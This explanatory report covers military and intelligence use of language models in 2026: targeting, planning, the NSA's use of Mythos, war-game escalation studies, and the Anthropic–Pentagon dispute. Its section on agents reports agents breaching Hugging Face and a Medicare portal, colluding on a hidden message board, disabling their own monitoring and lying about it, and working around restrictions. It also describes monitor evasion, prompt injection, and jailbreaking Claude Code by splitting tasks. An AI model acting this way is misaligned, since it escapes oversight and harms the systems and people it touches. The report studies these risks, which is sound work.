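Journalists have connected Claude to two American operations in 2026. The first was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), but two sources told Axios the same thing (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

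Axios's sources said the military used Claude both in preparing for the Maduro raid and during it, according to Briefly's *Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude during Maduro raid*. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so it may have done the same here. Anthropic would not comment on any particular operation.

The American air and missile campaign in Iran began on 28 February. *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the military used Claude there within hours of the government banning it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of Central Command's uses for Claude: "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

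The Washington Post went further, citing sources who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). This describes the system as a whole, so it is unclear which part did what. Coordinates would more naturally come from the location data attached to an image than from a language model. A language model could plausibly help rank targets, since that involves weighing written reports and the commander's aims.

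Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven was more important to American targeting in Iran than Claude, which was one component inside it. This disputes the common assumption that Claude was the main driver, and it fits the history of Maven better than the headlines about Claude do. However, if the Post's sources are right that Maven with Claude prioritised the targets, the model may have influenced which ones officers looked at first, which matters even if officers approved every strike.

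American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. This figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers worked at the same time and planners had prepared some of the targets in advance. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The pace also depended on aircraft, missiles and the state of Iran's air defences, and no published study separates the software's effect from these.

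Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that an investigation found the United States responsible, according to officials cited by the New York Times. That finding alone does not show whether Maven or a language model played any part in choosing the building.

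The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven with other models, so reports from the first weeks of the war may not describe how the system behaves today.

### Operational planning

Military planning begins with a commander's aim and a description of the forces, terrain and supplies on both sides. Staff officers work out several courses of action, consider how the enemy might respond to each, and write orders for the one the commander chooses. A language model can draft these options, play the enemy in a simulated battle or look for contradictions in an order. Officers still have to check whether a plan is physically possible, because a model can write a convincing plan for a convoy that has too little fuel.

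The Wall Street Journal's mention of simulated battle scenarios in Iran is the strongest public evidence that an American headquarters has used a language model for wartime planning. The Journal did not say whether any commander changed a plan as a result. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an AI assistant about a battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and carrying one forward, but the scenario was invented and the features shown were still planned. A March 2026 company blog post describes something closer to a working product, in which an agent receives detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps.

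Logistics is a less developed use of the models. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. But Stanley told a conference later in September that the Pentagon was good at "tactical use cases" and not yet good at connecting its supply chains, Harper reports. He wanted to know what the military should do today to prepare for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days. A language model can read supply contracts and maintenance notes, but it can't answer that question if the stock records are in systems that don't exchange data.

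Most of the public evidence on China consists of purchasing records, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 connected to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found that many of the suppliers were universities and fairly young private companies, as well as large state arms makers. A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, covering command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

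Those records are too old to show much about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight R1 model became famous in January 2025. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and connected organisations. That October, Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

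A contract award is better evidence of adoption than a tender, which only shows that some office wanted a product. Neither proves that a company delivered something useful or that soldiers rely on it. Counting procurement records can also understate adoption, since a PLA unit can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without buying anything from the company. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public records.

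The same Reuters investigation described a planning system that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built on DeepSeek. They said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. This research claim is about speed and does not show that the assessments are accurate. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, also displayed a military vehicle, at most a prototype, that was said to use DeepSeek and carry out combat-support tasks by itself.

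In September 2025 Britain's defence ministry and Palantir agreed to develop AI for planning and targeting, with possible work worth up to £750 million over five years. NATO has a research group on military applications of language models. When Johansson and Riihonen surveyed the field, the group was studying how to adapt commercial models and their prompts. Maven was the only one of NATO's own efforts that had clearly gone beyond research.

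### Cyber operations and the National Security Agency

In cyber work, the model looks for flaws in a program's code or in a running system. It may also write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. A specialist tests whether the flaw is real. Defenders then repair it, while an agency that spies on foreign networks may keep it secret and use it. Defence and attack start with the same steps, so testing a model for defence also reveals a lot about its value for attack.

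The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model especially good at finding software flaws, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the NSA was one of 40 organisations with access, and that it tested the model on Microsoft software and compared it with its other tools.

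The agency also used the model against American systems. Senator Mark Warner said in June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the NSA's director. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) explains that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model did find flaws in classified systems during the test. Testers with permission and inside knowledge have a much easier job than a foreign attacker, who must first reach an isolated network.

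Evidence of offensive use comes mainly from anonymous sources. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls them "forward deployed engineers", a common term for staff who adapt a product at the customer's site. He adds his own inference that the targets were "presumably" China and Iran.

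The phrase "offensive cyber operations" can mean anything from looking for a flaw to shutting down a power station. By August, officials described the NSA's use of Mythos as "experimental". The agency was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Public accounts don't establish whether anyone has used a flaw that Mythos found to break into one of those networks.

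In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the government restricted its export, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under existing arrangements. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". At the same time, the Pentagon did not allow the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code. The exception for the NSA suggests that officials thought Mythos was hard to replace, at least for this task.

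OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO operators built and used agents in an exercise with the company's help, according to Defense One. The exercise shows that operators can use the tools, but not that NATO has put them on its working networks.

The best public account of how Chinese cyber operations use language models comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. It reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Anthropic would not have seen any of this if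 the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Classification and office work

Officials also want AI to help decide what should be secret. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a small pilot, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about which models it would use, so it is unclear whether ACME depends on a commercial language model.

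The pilot concerns original classification, the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Hundreds of officials have this authority. According to an Air Force notice, their old programs lead to frequent errors and too much secrecy, and there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Reading the backlog at one minute a page would take nearly 1,200 people a full working year.

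An AI tool could compare a document with existing guidance and propose a classification level for each paragraph, for an official to accept or change. Feinberg wants ACME eventually to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions. That could mean a searchable record of decisions made by people, or software that in effect makes the decisions. The difference matters because the executive order on classification relies on an official's judgement of the damage that disclosure could cause.

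Josh Wallin, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said the Pentagon classifies too much information and thought automation could help. But he worried that an automated system might misclassify documents faster than people do, and that nobody would notice before the information reached an ally with weaker security. A tool that checks each document separately would also miss secrets that an opponent could uncover only by combining several documents.

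Maven also has a disclosure portal for sharing intelligence with allies. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, the portal tracks requests, sends releasable material to partners and includes a library of disclosure rules that users can search with a language model. Searching the rules this way is fairly safe, as long as the official deciding on a release reads the rule itself and not just the model's explanation of it.

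Ordinary office work gets less attention, though it probably involves more people than all the other tasks. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former Pentagon official, listed personnel, healthcare, logistics and auditing as "low-hanging fruit" in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, agreed and added defence manufacturing, where he hoped frontier models would help the United States catch up with China. Both companies have an interest in this view because they sell to governments, but it fits what the models do for civilian employers.

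Staff can paste notes into GenAI.mil and get back a draft memo or summary, which they then edit and send under their own names. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it, partly to make them learn the skill. Orders like this also raise the platform's usage totals.

Other armed forces are buying similar tools. France's armed forces ministry announced in January 2026 that it had signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, giving its forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how many people use the models. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that a PLA hospital in China had approved using a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to its doctors.

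## How reliable the models are in military and intelligence work

Researchers outside government cannot test the models running on classified networks, so they test commercial versions, mostly in war games. In these games, a language model plays or advises a country's leader and chooses from a fixed list of actions. Models have often escalated the simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war, but small changes to the instructions can sharply alter their choices.

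### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that later researchers have reused. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model was run ten times from each of three starting points: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

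The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in one or two of every thousand actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7 per cent, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps.

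*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. The study reran the conflict-free version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model with little safety training. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

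They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature, but results from one small model are weak support for that conclusion. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their own aims, and a government trying to deter an invasion might be badly served by an adviser that always looks for a way to back down. However, the experiment does show how much the people who write a model's standing instructions can influence it, since the added text was under 50 words.

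*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the same game to study targeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, each with six countries and 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on military targets, five dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Drinkall counted the strikes that broke this rule and estimated the casualties from each type of strike using records of past conflicts.

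At least one country struck a civilian target in about 17 per cent of Gemini's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's and 67 per cent of Llama's. On average, Llama ordered 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The models hit dual-use targets, which can be lawful, at similar rates. Across all three, expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

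Even Llama rarely chose civilian targets, given that six countries taking three actions each per turn can take 252 actions in a simulation. But a commander would not accept an officer who ordered a strike on a hospital once in a hundred decisions. The game also labelled every target correctly. Officers in a real headquarters often don't know what a building is, and this experiment did not test whether a model can tell.

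Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

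In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Two were accidents produced by the game, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

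GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games when the scenario had no deadline and in every game when it had one. Its win rate against the other two models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. He also notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

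### From the games to real decisions

Researchers have since tested GPT-5.2 in two other nuclear exercises, which makes it possible to compare one model across three designs.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for only the last move of a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, a launch would win immediately, and the enemy could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians.

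In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists, and varied which country was making the decision. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

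| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One final move in a game it should win, with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne | Leading a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | Tactical weapons in 64 per cent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a realistic crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |

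A game with many turns offers many chances to use a weapon, so a share of games and a share of answers are not directly comparable. Even so, the same model went from almost always launching to almost never launching, and the setting and the rules for winning seem to explain much of that difference. Neither Payne's 20 out of 21 nor the low figure from Jensen and colleagues is a reliable estimate of the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

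A model's decisions can depend on the language and wording of the prompt. In the scenario where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, though the instruction had no bearing on whether a launch made sense.

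A model's answers can vary even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. In the crisis scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once can't tell that the next answer might have been different. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but would lose some of the speed that headquarters want from the model. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, as Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

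Most of the studies do not compare models with humans, so it is hard to say whether a model is more reckless than the officers it would advise. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts. Nothing is at stake in any of these games, and a model may have learned from fiction and strategy books that a game about a nuclear crisis is supposed to escalate. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but the models may not have treated them as real.

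The age of the models matters too, but it is unclear whether newer models are more reliable. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5 in the 2024 game, which suggested that later models might escalate less still, but the much newer models in Payne's games used nuclear weapons freely. Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones. Because the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, academic studies will usually describe models that it is already replacing.

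The most important difference from real use is that people make the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, and no government has announced that a language model may order an attack. Known uses are more modest, such as summarising reports and suggesting which targets to look at first. A model can still influence the result by leaving out an option or describing doubtful evidence as firm, and safety then depends on whether the person reading its answer notices.

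### Whether people catch the errors

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both mistakes can kill people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

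They also ran one of the few experiments with future officers. In 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' trust matched the quality of the advice more closely than the public's did. This is encouraging for training, but the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and they were not under fire or facing hundreds more targets to review that day.

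Medicine offers better evidence on trained professionals. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

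People come to rely on AI advice because it helps them a lot when it is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnosis exercise with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, and that showing its reasons doesn't reliably help. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after consulting AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups felt that the AI had influenced them but could not reliably tell whether it had helped.

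People can still miss a model's errors when the model becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has read 500 good summaries has little reason to check the next one against the original report. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes overall, but people are more likely to miss those that remain.

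None of these experiments tested experienced officers using a language model during an operation, so the medical results suggest a risk in military work but don't measure it. The conditions that increase over-reliance, such as advice that is usually right and hard to check, seem common in intelligence work. An officer's approval is a weak check if a campaign as fast as the one in Iran leaves only seconds to read the file.

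### Failures specific to classified settings

Language models sometimes state false things fluently. When a public chatbot does this, millions of users can check it against other sources and complain. On a classified network, a model may summarize a report that only a few dozen people are cleared to read, and the officer who receives the summary may not be one of them. If the officer copies a false statement from the summary into a new report, retrieval software may later show that report to another analyst, to whom it looks like confirmation. Analysts made this kind of circular mistake long before AI, but a model can quickly spread one error through many documents. Links to the original passages help if the reader has permission and time to open them.

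Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in documents, because they deliberately collect text written by their opponents. Cutting the network off from the internet does not stop this, since the agency itself brings the documents in. Isolation does make it harder to get stolen information out, but it doesn't prevent planted instructions from making the model leave something out of a summary or understate a threat.

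Someone might also tamper with the weights. A hash check on the files would miss a change made before the developer computed the hash, or a flaw that entered through the training data. An altered model could pass every test and fail only in circumstances its testers never tried. Buying from several developers reduces the harm one bad model can do, but the government must then trust more organisations to protect their files.

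Independent researchers have found many of the known weaknesses of commercial models, but their results may not apply to the classified versions, which may refuse fewer requests and work with different instructions and tools. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend independent testing of each complete system. On a classified network, only people with security clearances can run these tests, and most of those people work for the agencies that bought the system or the companies that sold it.

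### Agents on sensitive networks

The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are the best public evidence of how agents can misbehave inside computer networks. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

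Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

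Some of these agents were being tested on hacking, and the incidents are a small part of what agents do. The lack of public reports of similar incidents on classified networks is weak reassurance, because such reports would probably be secret, and the developers sometimes took months to notice or disclose what had happened on networks they controlled.

The most worrying detail for a classified network is that the agents were supposed to be isolated. A barrier around the network keeps its agents off the internet, but inside it they may still reach one another, shared files and other people's programs. An agent that works around restrictions resembles an insider with a valid account, and separating networks has never protected them much against insiders. The sensible precaution is to give each agent access only to the files it needs for its task, and to require a person's approval before it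 changes or sends anything. These limits make agents slower and less useful, and an organisation ordered to adopt agents quickly will be tempted to relax the limits.

Agents also have to be monitored, and this is getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

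Those models were following instructions to escape, so the result concerns their abilities rather than what they would do unprompted. It still matters for the design of classified systems. A monitor like Claude Gov's, which can't block anything, might be adequate for a chatbot but is insufficient for an agent that can act between prompts. Military administrators would need to record an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and have enough cleared staff to follow up on warnings. Even then, the written reasoning might be incomplete.

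### Required tests and public results

US policy requires testing, but mostly in general terms. The White House's June memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and does not mention users relying too heavily on the models. At the Pentagon, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute.

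A separate executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials had not released it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers any of the failures that matter in military work. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while the administration worked with companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

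Most public results come from universities, think tanks, independent evaluators and the developers themselves, and nearly all concern commercial models. The public cannot see the scores from the Pentagon's own tests of Claude. Keeping some results secret makes sense, since a list of a model's weaknesses would help an enemy. Publishing an overall error rate for translation or summarising would reveal much less, and would let Congress and outside experts judge whether the models are good enough for the work.

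The independence of the official testers is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government's AI testing centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Fixing American networks first may be reasonable if a model is very good at finding flaws in them, but the delay means that testers who don't answer to the White House start later, possibly after the military has begun using the model.

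## Who decides what the models may be used for

Law and military rules set some limits on what a model may be used for, and the developer's contract may add others. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep technical control over the system after delivery. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should make the final decision about how the models may be used.

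### Limits on an isolated network

Law and military rules apply on every network. An officer who chooses a target with a language model must follow the same laws of war as one who uses a paper map. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires such weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the defence secretary can rewrite it without approval from Congress. Commanders, military lawyers, inspectors general and the few people in Congress with access must enforce these rules, because nobody else can see what users ask the model to do.

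A contract still binds the government, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can neither see nor block a breach on a classified network. If someone with access reported a breach, the company could sue or stop supplying new models, but the copy already installed would keep running.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work without any connection to the developer. But they are crude, because the model has only the text it is given, which usually doesn't show whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or whether a translation will help someone plan an air strike. Users can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, as the hackers who misused Claude Code did. Anyone with the weights and the skill can also retrain the model to refuse less.

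The developer loses technical control of a model once it delivers it, but regains some influence with each new version, because it decides how to train the next model and whether to supply it. A customer satisfied with an old model could ignore that influence, but the Pentagon wants the newest ones.

### Two limits and a deadline

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make the model available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and by January its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

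Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That argument applies to present models, and better ones could make it obsolete. Anthropic believed that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies generally need a court order to tap a citizen's phone, but they have bought location records from commercial brokers without one. A shortage of staff used to limit what they could do with such data. A language model could help turn the data into a profile of every person it covers, and much of that might be legal.

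In the Department of War strategy of 9 January, Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models free from usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". Under this wording, the Pentagon itself decides on any use that the law does not address.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, came to suspect that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. By his account, the company's leaders told him on 4 December that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January raid in Venezuela. Michael wrote that this raised questions about whether the company would disable its software, according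 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The evidence before the California court did not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The December proposal, if Michael described it correctly, is the better reason for alarm, because an officer can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an operation.

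On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

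Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and the Pentagon began moving its work to other models.

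### Two laws and two rulings

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier through which someone could sabotage or spy on government systems. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that officials should have heard the company before punishing it, and that they had retaliated against it for protected speech. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to measures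 so broad that they reached agencies with no military role and contractors' private business.

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Officials had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. They were still negotiating a contract with Anthropic when they declared it hostile, and they later discussed working with it on Mythos. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by signing.

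The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington and the only court that can review designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

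On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever that person's motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

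He was right that the Pentagon depends on future versions. But every developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading the law could cover OpenAI or Google as easily as Anthropic if either refused a demand. Judge Karen Henderson warned of this in her dissent. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", it requires deliberate subversion and deceit and does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of usage restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

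The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but they disagree about free speech. In the passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still awarded it a large contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Responding to much the same argument, Lin said that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

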